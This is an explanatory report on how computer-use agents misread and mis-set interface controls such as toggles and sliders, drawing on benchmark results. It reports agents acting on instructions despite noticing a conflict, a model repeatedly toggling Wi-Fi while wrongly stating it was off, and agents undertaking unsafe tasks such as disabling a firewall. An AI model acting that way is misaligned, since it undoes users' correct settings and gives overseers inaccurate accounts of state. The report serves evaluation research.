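# Simple interface errors by language-model agents: toggles, state tracking and false reports of success

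## How an agent operates an interface, and what a toggle demands of it

A computer-use agent is a language model with tools that let it observe and operate software through its interface. It receives a picture or a description of the screen and responds with clicks, keystrokes and scrolls. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released such a tool to developers as a public beta in October 2024. The announcement, *Developing a computer use model*, described two mishaps that occurred while the company was filming demonstrations. In one, Claude accidentally stopped a long-running screen recording with a click, and all the footage was lost. In the other, Claude stopped working on a coding demonstration and started looking at photographs of Yellowstone National Park.

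Anthropic has since replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model that lost the recording, several times. Anthropic did not describe the control or explain the click, so Claude may have misread a button or clicked in the wrong place. But as in more recent errors, an ordinary click did the damage because of the state the software was in. The same click would probably have done no harm if no recording had been under way.

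### The observe-act loop

The model operates a computer through a developer's program. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer documentation for the August 2026 version, describes the procedure. The program sends the model the user's instruction and a list of 17 tools, including separate tools for taking a screenshot, clicking and typing. The model replies with a structured request, such as a left click at 512 pixels across and 742 down. The program performs the click on a real or virtual machine and sends back a result. The model reads the result and either makes another request or answers the user in plain text. In Anthropic's sample code, a reply without a tool request ends the task, so the model decides when to stop unless the run first reaches a cap on the number of rounds.

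A screenshot request returns an image, but a click may return only a short text such as "OK". This confirms that the program carried out the click but gives no information about its effect on the software. If the model tries to press the switch for a 7:00 alarm and receives "OK", the alarm could now be on or off, or the click could have landed on the empty space beside the switch. The model needs a new observation to tell which of these happened.

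The model can also request several actions at once, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot, and the program runs them in order before the model sees any results. Anthropic says Claude typically ends such a batch with a screenshot. Because the model sees the screen only through screenshots, which Anthropic compared to a flipbook in 2024, it can miss a notification that appears briefly between them.

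So there are two states to keep apart. Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software*, examined 40 open-source agents and gave each state its own symbol. The state of the environment covers the controls, the open windows, the keyboard focus, the permissions, and whatever is still loading. The state of the agent consists of what the model has to work from: the observations so far, the history of actions, any stored memory and its own earlier reasoning. One turn of the loop takes the pair to a new pair:

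(environment, agent) at step t → (environment, agent) at step t + 1

A click changes the environment, but the agent's picture of it changes only when a tool returns information or the model infers what must have happened. That picture goes out of date if an application is slow to redraw, if another program changes the setting, or if the tools fail, for example by delivering the click to the wrong window. A person's idea of a phone's settings can go out of date too, but a person usually watches the switch while pressing it and sees whether it changes.

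### One switch in a screenshot and in an accessibility tree

Of the agents that Shao and colleagues examined, 58% observe the software only through screenshots, 15% use only structured descriptions of the interface, and 27% use both.

The main structured description is the accessibility tree, which exists for screen readers and other assistive tools. *Accessible Name and Description Computation 1.2*, from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes web standards, describes it as a parallel structure that the browser builds from the page's code. Each object in the tree has a role (such as button, menu item or switch), states and properties. Desktop operating systems have their own equivalents.

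A switch looks different on screen and in the accessibility tree. W3C's *Switch Example Using HTML Button* shows an outlined container with a solid rectangle inside it to mark the position, and the word "on" or "off" next to it. In the accessibility tree, the same switch is an object with the role "switch", a name, and an attribute called aria-checked whose value is true or false. W3C hides the words "on" and "off" from assistive tools because a screen reader would otherwise announce the state twice.

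An agent that works from the tree can therefore read the state as a word, while one that works from pixels has to judge it from a small drawing in which two pixels separate the rectangle from the container's border. Developers often have to shrink screenshots to fit the model's image limits, which makes the state harder to judge. Anthropic's toolset includes a zoom action for inspecting a region at full resolution.

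*TACTILE* (Liu, Zhong and Shi, 2026) notes that a screenshot showing the word "Send" usually does not reveal whether the word belongs to an enabled button, or what change would confirm that a press had worked. The paper's system consults the accessibility tree first, but the paper warns that real applications often expose trees that are incomplete, stale or misleading. Some content, such as a drawing canvas or a remote desktop, may have no useful entry in the tree.

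The tree can list the wrong state for a custom toggle button, because the page's programmer has to write the code that updates that state. For a standard web checkbox, the browser does this automatically. Inclusive Components, a site about accessible web design, gives a short script that reads the button's recorded state at each click and writes the opposite. If a programmer changes the setting and the button's colour but forgets to update the recorded state, the tree keeps listing the old state while the picture shows the new one.

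The state can also be lost between the tree and the model. The sample page reading in Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, a toolset for work inside web pages, consists of short lines that each give an element's role, name and reference number, such as the line for a button named "Search". That is enough for the links, button and text box in the sample. For a switch, the developer's program must also print the checked value, or the model's input will show that the switch exists but not whether it is on.

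### What a press does

A toggle is a control with two states that each press reverses. Wu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *See, Think, Act*, count toggle buttons, switches and checkboxes among them, and code the state as 0 for off and 1 for on. Write s for the current state and d for the state that the user wants. Then

press(s) = 1 − s

set to d(s) = d

The second line defines a set-to-state command, which specifies the wanted end state. Its result does not depend on s, whereas the result of a press depends only on s.

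Users mostly give set-to-state instructions. "Turn on the 7:00 alarm" means d = 1, whatever the alarm's current state, but the switch on the screen accepts only presses. To choose the right action, the agent also needs the current state s, which the instruction does not contain. It should press only if s ≠ d. For the alarm, this gives four cases.

| Alarm now (s) | Instruction (d) | Correct action | If the agent presses | If the agent leaves it alone |
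|---|---|---|---|---|
| off (0) | turn on (1) | press | on | off: missed press |
| on (1) | turn on (1) | leave alone | off: unneeded press | on |
| on (1) | turn off (0) | press | off | on: missed press |
| off (0) | turn off (0) | leave alone | on: unneeded press | off |

Papers on the subject call an unneeded press a false positive and a missed press a false negative. An unneeded press is arguably worse, because it undoes a setting that was already correct. If a user asks for an alarm that is already on, for example, the press turns it off.

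The same arithmetic shows why trying again is risky. Suppose the alarm is off and the user wants it on. The agent presses the toggle and the alarm goes on, but the application is slow to redraw, so the next screenshot still shows the switch off. (Anthropic's sample code pauses for half a second after a click to let the interface update.) The agent concludes that the press failed and presses again. This turns the alarm off, because press(press(s)) = 1 − (1 − s) = s. Any even number of presses leaves a toggle where it started. A command that sets the alarm to on is instead idempotent, which means that repeating it has the same effect as giving it once.

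The agent in this example followed the rule, pressing because it believed that s = 0 and wanted d = 1. It failed because it was wrong about the state, and applying the rule to a wrong belief always leaves a toggle in state 1 − d, the opposite of the request. If told to turn the alarm on, the agent will press unnecessarily if it thinks the alarm is off when it is on, and will fail to press if it thinks the alarm is on when it is off. An agent that applies the rule and aims its clicks perfectly will therefore get toggles right exactly as often as it reads their state correctly.

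An agent might also skip the comparison and press a switch whenever an instruction mentions one. It will succeed whenever the switch starts in the wrong position. A test in which every switch starts that way cannot distinguish this agent from one that checks first.

Some browser automation tools have set-to-state commands. Playwright, a library for automating browsers, has a "check" method that ticks a box. According to HexDocs' *Playwright.Locator*, which documents a version of the library for another programming language, the method returns immediately if the box is already ticked. One of Playwright's own tests, copied in Debian's *test_check.py*, creates a ticked box, calls "check" on it and confirms that it is still ticked. Anthropic's browser toolset offers both kinds of action, with one tool that clicks an element and another that sets a form element's value directly, using true or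 false for a checkbox.

A command of this kind moves the comparison between s and d from the model to a program, which reads s from the page when it acts. The model still has to pick the right control and the right value, and the command has to be available. Playwright's method, as HexDocs describes it, raises an error for anything other than a checkbox or a radio button. Anthropic's toolset for the full desktop has no such command. Its 17 tools are for viewing the screen, moving and clicking the mouse, pressing keys, or waiting, so the model has to make the comparison itself.

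### Labels that mislead people too

A toggle's current state, s, is sometimes hard for anyone to read. For example, the label "Mute" on an audio player's button may name a state (the sound is muted) or an action (pressing the button mutes the sound). The sound is off in the first case and on in the second.

W3C's *Button Pattern*, a guide for web developers, allows two designs for a mute button. In one, the label is always "Mute" and a separate pressed state shows whether the sound is off, so a screen reader announces something like "Mute toggle button pressed" when it is. The user can't tell from the label alone whether the sound is on. In the other design, the button has no pressed state and its label changes from "Mute" to "Unmute" when the sound is turned off, so "Mute" means that the sound is on. A user who wants silence and finds this button marked "Unmute" should leave it alone, because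 the sound is already off, even though the label contains the word "mute".

Changing a toggle's label and its pressed state together can confuse users, and Inclusive Components advises never doing so. Its example is a play button that becomes a pause button in the pressed position while the video is running, which could mean either that the video is paused or that pressing the button will pause it. PatternFly, an open-source collection of interface components, warns about a switch that a screen reader would announce as "Hide details off", a phrase that most listeners would have to work out.

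Blind users can also be in much the same position as an agent that has received only "OK". Screen readers are less likely to announce a changed name than a changed state, according to *HTML button name change test*, a page on how well assistive tools support buttons whose names change. A user who presses "Play" may hear nothing and not know whether anything happened. Pressing again to make sure would stop the playback.

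### What "common-sense failure" means

In this report, a common-sense failure is an error in interface logic that an ordinary user would rarely make. Examples are switching off an alarm that is plainly on after being asked to turn it on, and pressing an unresponsive button the same way for the tenth time. Misjudging an ambiguous "Mute" button does not count, because people make that mistake too. Aiming at the right switch but missing it by a few pixels does not count either, because the agent's logic may be sound. That is a problem with grounding, which means linking an instruction to the right element or coordinates on the screen.

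The term refers only to the model's behaviour, not to how it thinks. An unneeded press can have several causes, so it is not enough to show that the model doesn't understand switches. The screenshot may have been too coarse to show the switch's position, or the accessibility tree may have held an old value. The model may also have received the correct state and pressed anyway. These causes require different fixes, and to tell them apart, an investigator needs a record of what the model had received when it acted.

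## Toggle controls: pressing a switch that is already right

Wu and colleagues released the state control benchmark in September 2025 and published it at CVPR, a computer vision conference, in June 2026. It tests whether agents check a switch before pressing it. In half of its cases, the toggle already matches the instruction, so the agent should declare the task complete without touching anything.

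### Building the benchmark

Wu and colleagues took screenshots from six public datasets, most of which record people or programs using phone apps. They kept the screenshots whose instructions contained phrases such as "turn on" or "disable". The datasets did not reliably record whether each switch was on or off, so the team worked this out from the screenshots in three steps.

They first collected the clickable elements on each screen. The datasets already included bounding boxes (rectangles drawn around an element) for some of these, and a screen-reading program called OmniParser added more. To find the toggles, they drew each box in red on its screenshot and asked two models, Qwen-2-VL-72B and GLM-4V, whether the element inside was a switch. They kept an element only if both models classified it as one. The same two models then separately labelled each toggle's state (on or off) and the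 setting it controlled, such as "product updates emails". They discarded any toggle on which the two models disagreed.

This left 40,918 labelled toggles. Wu and colleagues removed the red boxes and gave each screenshot two opposite instructions. For example, one screenshot shows a picture-in-picture setting that is on. "Turn off picture-in-picture" requires a click on the toggle, while "turn on picture-in-picture" requires the model to finish without clicking. Of the resulting 81,836 samples, the team set aside 8,184 for testing (4,092 toggles with two instructions each) and kept the rest for training.

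In each sample, the model gets one screenshot and one instruction and replies with one action, so it cannot look again and correct a mistake.

### Scoring decisions and clicks

A model can correctly decide to press a switch and then click in the wrong place, so Wu and colleagues use two kinds of score. The looser kind covers only the type of action, meaning whether the model clicked or declared the task complete. The stricter kind also requires the click to land on the toggle or within 4% of the screen's size from the labelled point. Similar tests commonly allow 14%, but a click that far off would miss most switches.

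For the screens where a press is needed, the authors report how often the model clicked at all, how often it hit the toggle, and how often it wrongly declared the task complete, which is a missed press. For the screens where the toggle is already right, they report how often the model correctly finished, how often it clicked anywhere, and how often its click would have hit the toggle. The last of these is the rate of unneeded presses. The rate of clicking anywhere is also useful, because it shows how inclined a model is to act even if its aim is poor. (Some replies were neither a click nor a finish, such as a scroll, and these count as wrong on both kinds of screen.)

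The headline score is the share of all samples on which the model gave exactly the right action. The two kinds of screen are equally common, so an agent that never clicks would score 50%, as would one that always clicks the correct toggle. A score near 50% is therefore not evidence of skill.

### The bias towards pressing

Wu and colleagues tested nine models without training them further. GPT-5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI and Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google are proprietary. Qwen-2-VL-72B is a large general model with open weights. The other five are smaller open models, with seven or eight billion parameters, that their developers trained specifically to operate interfaces. All figures are percentages.

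| Model | Headline score | Right type of action | Press needed: clicked | Press needed: hit the toggle | Already right: clicked | Already right: hit the toggle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.05 | 75.35 | 91.91 | 15.30 | 36.14 | 3.01 |
| GPT-4o | 27.17 | 72.40 | 97.04 | 6.60 | 48.83 | 2.39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.25 | 68.74 | 98.85 | 21.87 | 60.14 | 9.31 |
| Qwen-2-VL-72B | 66.42 | 87.59 | 96.21 | 53.89 | 20.67 | 6.33 |
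| GUI-R1-7B | 54.14 | 78.27 | 97.58 | 49.32 | 40.37 | 12.63 |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 43.95 | 67.16 | 98.51 | 52.10 | 64.10 | 28.67 |
| UI-TARS-7B | 47.45 | 67.14 | 94.33 | 54.94 | 48.29 | 17.62 |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 64.08 | 81.74 | 95.38 | 60.04 | 30.69 | 11.07 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 53.57 | 76.58 | 94.99 | 48.97 | 39.15 | 14.66 |

Five of the nine models scored lower than an agent that never clicks. When a press was needed, the models wrongly declared the task complete in fewer than 4% of cases, but when the toggle was already right, they clicked in 21% to 64%. OS-Atlas-7B did worst, choosing to click on 64.10% of the screens where nothing needed pressing. On 28.67% of these screens, its click would have hit the toggle and undone a correct setting. Qwen-2-VL-72B did best, but it still chose to click on 20.67% of these screens and would have undone the setting on 6.33%.

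The models partly account for the switch's position. OS-Atlas clicked less often when the toggle was already in the right position (64.10%) than when it needed changing (98.51%), and the drop was much larger for Qwen.

I don't think that ordinary misreading can explain the lopsided errors.

Every toggle appears in the test twice, with opposite instructions. If an agent always compared the current and wanted states but misread 10% of the toggles, each misread toggle would produce one missed press and one unneeded click, so both error rates would be 10%. OS-Atlas's rates were 1.27% for missed presses and 64.10% for unneeded clicks. Either the model skips the comparison on many screens, or its reading of the switch's position depends on the instruction.

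One of Wu and colleagues' recorded runs looks like the latter. They told OS-Atlas to turn on Wi-Fi on an emulated Android phone that already had it on. The model found the right settings page, wrote that the toggle was "currently off", and pressed it. At the next step it wrote the same sentence and pressed the same spot. It kept switching Wi-Fi off and on until the task failed. A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it chose an action, so the sentence could be a justification for a press it would have made anyway.

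The phone was part of a small live test of 20 tasks, such as turning an alarm or YouTube captions on or off. In four tasks, the setting was already right. Without extra training, UI-TARS completed 7 of the 20 tasks, AgentCPM-GUI completed 4 and OS-Atlas completed 2. The agents also had to find the right settings page, and the paper does not split the results by starting state, so it is unclear how many failures were unnecessary presses.

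### How poor aim distorts the scores

GPT-5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro all have headline scores under 40%. Much of their shortfall against the small open models comes from clicks that miss the toggle. GPT-5 clicked on 91.91% of the screens where a press was needed but hit the toggle on only 15.30%. About one in six of its clicks was on target, and about one in fifteen of GPT-4o's. GPT-5 chose the right type of action 75.35% of the time, compared with 67.16% for OS-Atlas, which has the higher headline score.

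*ProBench* (2025) describes a similar problem in which Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to hit the 7 on a calculator. It attributes such misses largely to a lack of training on interface data.

Some of the misses may instead come from a mismatch of scales. According to *GUI-Primitives* (2026), the providers of the Claude, GPT and Gemini models shrink large screenshots before the model sees them, and the model then gives coordinates for the smaller image. These coordinates must be converted back to the original scale. Wu and colleagues translated every model's actions into a common format, but they describe no correction for shrunken screenshots, and their prompt for the proprietary models did not specify a coordinate scale.

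A small mismatch between coordinate scales can make a click miss a switch. One toggle in the benchmark sits 894 units from the left on a scale of 0 to 1,000, which is pixel 966 on a screen 1,080 pixels wide. If a model answered "966" and the scoring program read it on the 0-to-1,000 scale, the click would be 72 units off and would miss, because the tolerance is 40.

It is hard to say how much this mattered for GPT-5. In *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (Huang, Ju and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 chose the right action on ordinary phone tasks in 76.22% of cases, with a click counted as right only if its coordinates also matched. That figure doesn't show how accurately GPT-5 clicks switches, because many buttons are larger than switches and not every task called for a click.

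Poor aim also makes a model's decisions look safer than they are. GPT-5 tried to click something on 36.14% of the already-right screens but would have undone the correct setting on only 3.01%, about a tenth of the rate for OS-Atlas. *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in a test of 90 desktop tasks that an agent should question or handle with care, such as disabling a firewall to "enhance security". One small model, Llama-3.2-11B, set out to do the undesirable thing in 88.8% of the tasks but finished it in only 17.7%.

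Aim has improved greatly since GPT-5. On *PointerBench* (2026), a test of precise clicking, GPT-5 scores 23.0%, the newer GPT-5.6 Sol 77.7% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 83.2%. (The scale problem also appears here. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, whose coordinates the testers did not convert, scores 0.2%, about the same as always clicking the centre of the screen.) A model with GPT-5's decisions and the newer models' aim would hit more of the switches it tried to press, including those that were already set correctly.

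*FineState-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can set a control to an exact value. It records clicks that miss the control separately from clicks that set the wrong state.

### Telling the model to check first

Wu and colleagues tried three changes to the prompt to stop models from clicking toggles that were already right. In the first, they told the model to compare the toggle's current state with the wanted one and to click only if they differed. In the second, they told the open models whether the target toggle was currently on or off. In the third, they gave the models both the true state and a template for reasoning through the comparison. The table shows how often, in percent, each model still clicked when the toggle was already right.

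| Model | No extra help | Told to compare | Given the true state | Given the true state and a template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 36.14 | 15.00 | not reported | not reported |
| GPT-4o | 48.83 | 25.88 | not reported | not reported |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.14 | 33.06 | not reported | not reported |
| Qwen-2-VL-72B | 20.67 | 20.99 | 7.70 | 10.26 |
| GUI-R1-7B | 40.37 | 16.13 | 26.78 | 14.81 |
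| OS-Atlas-7B | 64.10 | 43.57 | 61.73 | 46.60 |
| UI-TARS-7B | 48.29 | 27.83 | 42.67 | 26.56 |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 30.69 | 30.01 | 29.99 | 30.40 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 39.15 | 24.51 | 28.18 | 40.57 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that prompting "offers no fundamental improvement". That fits the results for Qwen and AgentCPM-GUI, whose behavior hardly changed with the instruction to compare. It seems too harsh for GPT-5, whose unneeded clicks fell by more than half while its missed presses rose only from 2.79% to 4.25%. Even with the prompt, though, GPT-5 clicked on about one in seven of the screens it should have left alone.

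When the prompt stated the toggle's true position, Qwen's unneeded clicks fell from 20.67% to 7.70%, so most of them probably came from failing to perceive that position. Qwen seems able to read a toggle's position when directed to it, because it was one of the two models that labelled the toggles. OS-Atlas barely changed. It still clicked on 61.73% of the screens where the toggle was already right, so better perception alone would not have fixed its behaviour. It may have ignored the line stating the position, since developers train such specialised models on a fixed prompt format.

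Retraining worked far better than prompting. After training with StaR, the paper's own method, four of the small models clicked on fewer than 4% of the screens where the switch was already right.

### A worked example with 1,000 accounts

The benchmark splits its cases evenly, but the split is often uneven in real jobs. Suppose a company wants a security setting on for all 1,000 of its user accounts, and it is already on for 900. An administrator tells an agent to go through the accounts one by one and make sure the setting is on.

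With OS-Atlas's rates from the benchmark, the agent would wrongly press the toggle in 28.67% of the 900 accounts that already had the setting on, switching it off in about 258. It would correctly press the toggle in 52.10% of the other 100, switching the setting on in about 52. That would leave about 694 accounts with the setting on (900 − 258 + 52), about 206 fewer than if the company had not used the agent.

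Whether a job like this does more good than harm depends on how many accounts need changing. Let p be the share that start with the setting off, c the rate of correct presses and h the rate of harmful ones. The agent fixes a share p × c of all accounts and breaks a share (1 − p) × h. It comes out ahead only if

p × c > (1 − p) × h, which means p > h / (h + c)

For OS-Atlas, the break-even share is 0.2867 / (0.2867 + 0.5210), or about 35%, so the agent helps only if more than about 350 of the 1,000 accounts start with the setting off. Qwen-2-VL-72B, the best untrained model, has a break-even share of about 10.5%, and even it would leave this company roughly where it started, with 897 accounts protected.

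More accurate clicking can leave fewer accounts protected. At GPT-5's measured rates, the agent ends with about 888 accounts protected, mostly because its clicks so rarely land on the toggle. If all of its clicks had landed there, it would have switched the setting off in 325 accounts and on in 92, leaving 667 protected. With perfect aim and the instruction to compare states first, the figure would be 852. The 667 and 852 figures are rough because some clicks on screens where the setting was already right may have been meant for something other than the toggle.

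The calculation assumes that the agent makes one attempt per account and that the benchmark's rates carry over to the company's software. An agent that looked again after each press might fix some of its mistakes, or it might get stuck in a loop as OS-Atlas did with Wi-Fi. The calculation also treats every click that misses the toggle as harmless. With OS-Atlas, about 319 of the 900 accounts that were already correct would get a click elsewhere on the page, and some of those clicks could change another setting.

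The 258 is also an average. All 1,000 accounts would probably use the same settings page, so an agent that misjudges the switch on one account may well misjudge it on most of them. The agent could therefore switch off almost none of the accounts or close to 900.

An administrator can avoid much of the risk by having an ordinary program list the accounts where the setting is off and giving the agent only those accounts. Every account on the list then needs a press, so the list has no correct settings for the agent to undo.

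### How reliable the labels are

Two models labelled the benchmark, so some of the labels are wrong. Wu and colleagues checked 100 annotations by hand and found that the two models were right about 81% and 80% of the time. If the models' mistakes were independent, the labels they agree on should be right about 94% of the time. In a further check of 200 samples from the finished benchmark, 91% of the state labels were correct, as were 92.5% of the labels for what the toggle controls.

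When a toggle's state label is wrong, both of its samples have the wrong answer, so a model that correctly presses the switch will seem to have made an unneeded press. If 9% of the state labels are wrong, this can account for at most 9 percentage points of any model's unneeded clicks. OS-Atlas's rate would still be at least 55%, so wrong labels don't explain the bias towards pressing. The small figures are less certain, because Qwen's 6.33% and GPT-5's 3.01% for hitting a toggle that was already right are both below the label error rate, and mislabelled toggles could in principle explain all of them.

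Qwen's lead over the other models also deserves some suspicion. The data include only toggles on which Qwen and GLM-4V agreed, a filter that removed many of the switches Qwen had misread. Where both models made the same mistake, their wrong answer was recorded as correct.

The selection probably makes the test easier for every model, because two annotators are most likely to disagree on switches that are hard to read. The test is also narrow. All its screenshots come from mobile interfaces, and 7,558 of the 8,184 test samples come from one dataset, Android in the Wild. The rates could be quite different for a desktop program or a company's administration page.

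### Evidence on newer models

None of the nine models dates from 2026. A brief search found no scores on this benchmark for models released that year, though some may exist. Newer models click more accurately, and they may also be less biased towards pressing.

The nearest evidence comes from a test that Huang and colleagues published in September 2026, which measures whether agents stop when an instruction makes no sense. Some instructions contradict themselves, such as saving a file by clicking the delete button. Others don't fit the screen, such as clicking the red button when every visible button is blue. The right response is to end the task and report the problem.

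Claude Sonnet 4.6, a 2026 model, did this for 31.46% of the self-contradictory instructions and 11.50% of those that did not fit the screen. GPT-5 did so for 4.38% and 1.14%. When the instruction did not fit the screen, both models still took the original type of action more than 70% of the time. Some agents mentioned the conflict in their reasoning but acted anyway.

Prompting the models to check whether the instruction was feasible raised Claude's scores to 58.51% and 42.16%, and GPT-5's to about 50% on both kinds. Two of the specialised interface models, UI-Venus and AgentCPM-GUI, hardly improved. AgentCPM-GUI had also not followed the extra instructions in the toggle test.

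These results suggest that at least one 2026 model still tends to act when it should stop. They don't measure how often it would press a switch that is already on. An instruction to turn on such a switch is sensible, and the agent only has to notice that the work is already done. That may be easier than telling a user that a request can't be carried out.

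## Reading a control's state and setting an exact value

Once an agent knows that a switch needs pressing, it only has to work out where to click. With a volume slider that runs from 0 to 100 in whole numbers, it also has to select the right one of 101 settings. Date pickers, dropdown lists and groups of options mostly fall between the two.

To set such a control, the agent must find it, find the part that changes its value, act on that part, and arrive at exactly the value the user wanted. It can fail at any step, even if the earlier ones succeeded. If a user wants to move an appointment from 30 November to 25 December, the agent may find the date picker and click "25", but choose 25 November because the calendar is still showing November.

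On a slider, the right place to click often has nothing drawn on it. Suppose the track runs from 0 to 100, with its left end at pixel L and its right end at pixel R. To set the volume to v, the agent has to click at

x = L + (v / 100) × (R − L)

If a volume slider's track runs from pixel 400 to pixel 1,400, a volume of 77.7% is at pixel 1,177. On a track 200 pixels long, each pixel changes the volume by half a percentage point, so no click gives exactly 77.7% and the agent needs another method, such as typing the number into a box.

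An agent needs to know the current value to set some of these controls, but not others. Choosing "Monthly" from a dropdown works like a set-to-state command, because the result is the same whatever the list showed before. A stepper, a number with plus and minus buttons beside it, is more like a toggle. To go from 3 guests to 5, the agent has to press plus twice. If it misreads the 3 as a 2, it will press three times and book for 6.

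### Where agents lose the value

*FineState-Bench* has 2,209 cases from desktop, web and phone interfaces, covering 23 types of control. The cases include 291 sliders, 138 dropdowns and lists, 129 switches and 115 date pickers. In each case, the model sees one screenshot and gives two points, one locating the control and one showing where to act to reach the target value. Human annotators drew boxes around the whole control and around the part that changes its value. They did this for both the current and the target setting because some controls move or resize as they change. The benchmark computes four success rates.

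| Success rate | Where the model's point must fall | Must the final value match the target? |
|---|---|---|
| Localization | On the control, as it is now | No |
| Interaction | On the part that changes the value, as it is now | No |
| Exact state at locate | On the control, as it would be at the target value | Yes |
| Exact state at interact | On the part that changes the value, as it would be at the target value | Yes |

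The last rate is the main score. UGround-7B, a small open model that specialises in finding things on screens, scored highest, with 32.8% on web pages and an average of 22.8% across the three platforms. It found the control in 53.0% of cases but failed at a later step in more than half of those. Gemini 2.5 Flash found the control in 36.4% of cases and scored 10.0%, while GPT-4o found it in 24.8% and scored 4.3%.

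The losses depend heavily on the type of control. The next table shows how often (in percent) two of the models found the control and how often they acted in the right place.

| Control | UGround: found it | UGround: acted in the right place | Gemini: found it | Gemini: acted in the right place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slider | 82.1 | 0.0 | 54.7 | 11.6 |
| Seek bar (position in a video or song) | 25.0 | 0.0 | 68.8 | 0.0 |
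| Stepper | 96.7 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 70.0 |
| Switch | 64.1 | 71.8 | 66.7 | 53.8 |
| Radio buttons (choose one option) | 67.6 | 61.8 | 91.2 | 67.6 |

UGround found most sliders but never acted in the right place on them. It did well on steppers, where the place to click is a visible button. This fits the formula above, because a model can locate a slider by its appearance but has to calculate where 77.7% lies on it.

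The same breakdown shows 0.0% for every model on date pickers, time pickers and dropdowns, even for finding the control. These zeros may only mean that the breakdown didn't include those controls. It is hard to believe that eight models failed to find a single dropdown, and the slider percentages fit a sample of 95 sliders, not 291, so the breakdown probably covers only part of the benchmark. The paper interprets the zeros as a persistent weakness.

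The final step, reaching the exact value, is also harder to judge than the score's name suggests, because a static screenshot cannot respond to a click. The final value comes from the annotations, not from running software. This may largely explain why, for six of the eight models, the average for hitting the right part is identical to the average for reaching the exact state. The paper concludes that a model which hits the right part usually gets the right value.

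### What a location hint adds

To find out why models fail, *FineState-Bench* added a helper model that looks at the screenshot before the tested model acts. The helper describes the control and draws a box around the place to act. With this help, Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 14.9 points on the exact-state score. That figure matches the mean of its gains with two helpers, 15.7 points with GPT-4o and 14.1 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself.

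Most of the benefit came from the box. When Gemini generated its own descriptions and boxes, the description alone raised its average from 10.0% to 10.2%, the box alone to 21.3%, and the two together to 24.1%. The paper concludes that models fail mainly at locating where to act, with visual perception a secondary cause.

The experiment does not cleanly separate seeing from deciding, because the helper knows the target value when it draws the box. In the paper's slider example, the box is 2.2% of the screen's width and is centred on the point to click for 77.7%. Such a box shows the agent where the slider is and also spares it from calculating where to click.

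Gemini scored higher with its own boxes, so it could evidently work out more positions than it got right when answering directly. Part of its low score therefore came from having to name a point immediately. Even with the boxes, it failed in about three quarters of cases, either because many boxes were wrong or because it often ignored them.

The test's default prompt gives the control's current value and asks the model to change it to another. The model therefore doesn't have to read the current value or decide whether a change is needed, and both decisions matter for toggles. Because every such prompt calls for a change, these prompts can't reveal the bias towards pressing.

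Real agents can also drag a slider, look at the result and adjust it, whereas this test gives each model one action on a still picture. Most of the eight models date from 2024, and newer ones aim far better, so the scores are out of date. Some of the misses may also reflect how the annotators drew the target boxes. When two people independently boxed the part to act on, the median overlap between their boxes was 68%.

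### What a screenshot leaves out

Liu and colleagues point out that an agent usually can't tell from a screenshot whether a control is enabled, selected, focused or expanded. Clicking a disabled button does nothing. The selected item is the one the next command will affect, the focused field is the one that will receive typing, and an expanded menu has its options open. Most software gives some visual cue, such as grey text or a thin outline, but the cue can be faint, and a blinking text cursor may be invisible at the moment of the screenshot. An accessibility tree can give all of these states in words, and a slider's position as a number.

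Tactile, their system for Mac computers, turns this information into a short list of possible targets. Each entry gives the target's name or text, state, position and supported actions. If the tree lists a button that accepts a press, Tactile can press it through the accessibility interface without using coordinates. If the tree has nothing useful, Tactile falls back on text it recognises in the screenshot, and then on the picture itself.

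Liu and colleagues tested Tactile with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on desktop tasks with a limit of 100 steps.

| Tasks | Codex alone | Codex with Tactile |
|---|---|---|
| All | 41.1% | 50.0% |
| Useful accessibility data | 45.2% | 55.3% |
| Poor accessibility data | 27.8% | 33.3% |

The gain was larger where the accessibility data was useful, as one would expect if structured state helps, but the evidence is thin. The percentages fit a set of about 150 tasks, with successes rising from 62 to 75, and from 10 to 12 on the 36 tasks with poor data. Tactile also adds text recognition, a consistent coordinate system and a fresh look after each action, so the gain can't all be credited to structured state.

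In a second comparison, on 96 tasks, Codex, Claude Code, OpenCode and Goose all scored higher with Tactile. Codex rose from 38.5% to 50.0% and Goose from 41.7% to 43.8%. But each task's score "with Tactile" is the best of three runs, one of which did not use Tactile, so it cannot fall below the baseline. Keeping the best of three runs would tend to raise any agent's score, even without Tactile. Liu and colleagues describe these figures as an upper bound.

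More structure also means more elements to search. In one recorded task, an agent scheduled a Zoom meeting for a Friday evening. The tree listed 52 candidates when Zoom opened, 412 elements after the scheduling window appeared, and 468 with the date picker open. A tool that passes on only the most likely candidates shortens the model's input, but it may leave out the day the user wants.

### When the structured state is wrong

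An agent that relies on the accessibility tree will act on errors in it. Zecchini (2026), in *How AI Agents Use Websites, Where They Fail, and What to Fix*, describes tests by Merj, a web consultancy, in which the testers deliberately gave two buttons misleading accessibility labels. When asked to save the document, one agent first pressed "Cancel" in all 25 attempts.

A screen-reader user would probably have made the same mistake, so the agent's logic may have been sound. A sighted user would have relied on the text on the buttons. The result also shows that repeating a task does not help when the label is wrong, because the agent makes the same error each time.

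Merj sells this kind of testing, and the result concerns one agent on a page built to mislead it. Zecchini warns that the findings apply only to the versions tested, since some scenarios that failed in December 2025 may pass now. Still, accidental labelling errors are common enough that an agent should compare the accessibility tree with the screenshot where it can. If a button is labelled "Save" in the tree but "Cancel" in the screenshot, the agent has good reason to stop and look more closely.

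### Agents that receive both

An agent given both sources may not use them. In *Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), eight blind screen-reader users tried an agent on their own Windows computers for three weeks, issuing 1,258 commands in 12 applications, including Word, Excel and Zoom. The agent used GPT-5 during the study, and the researchers later repeated the commands with four other models. At every step, each model received a screenshot, the accessibility tree and the recent history.

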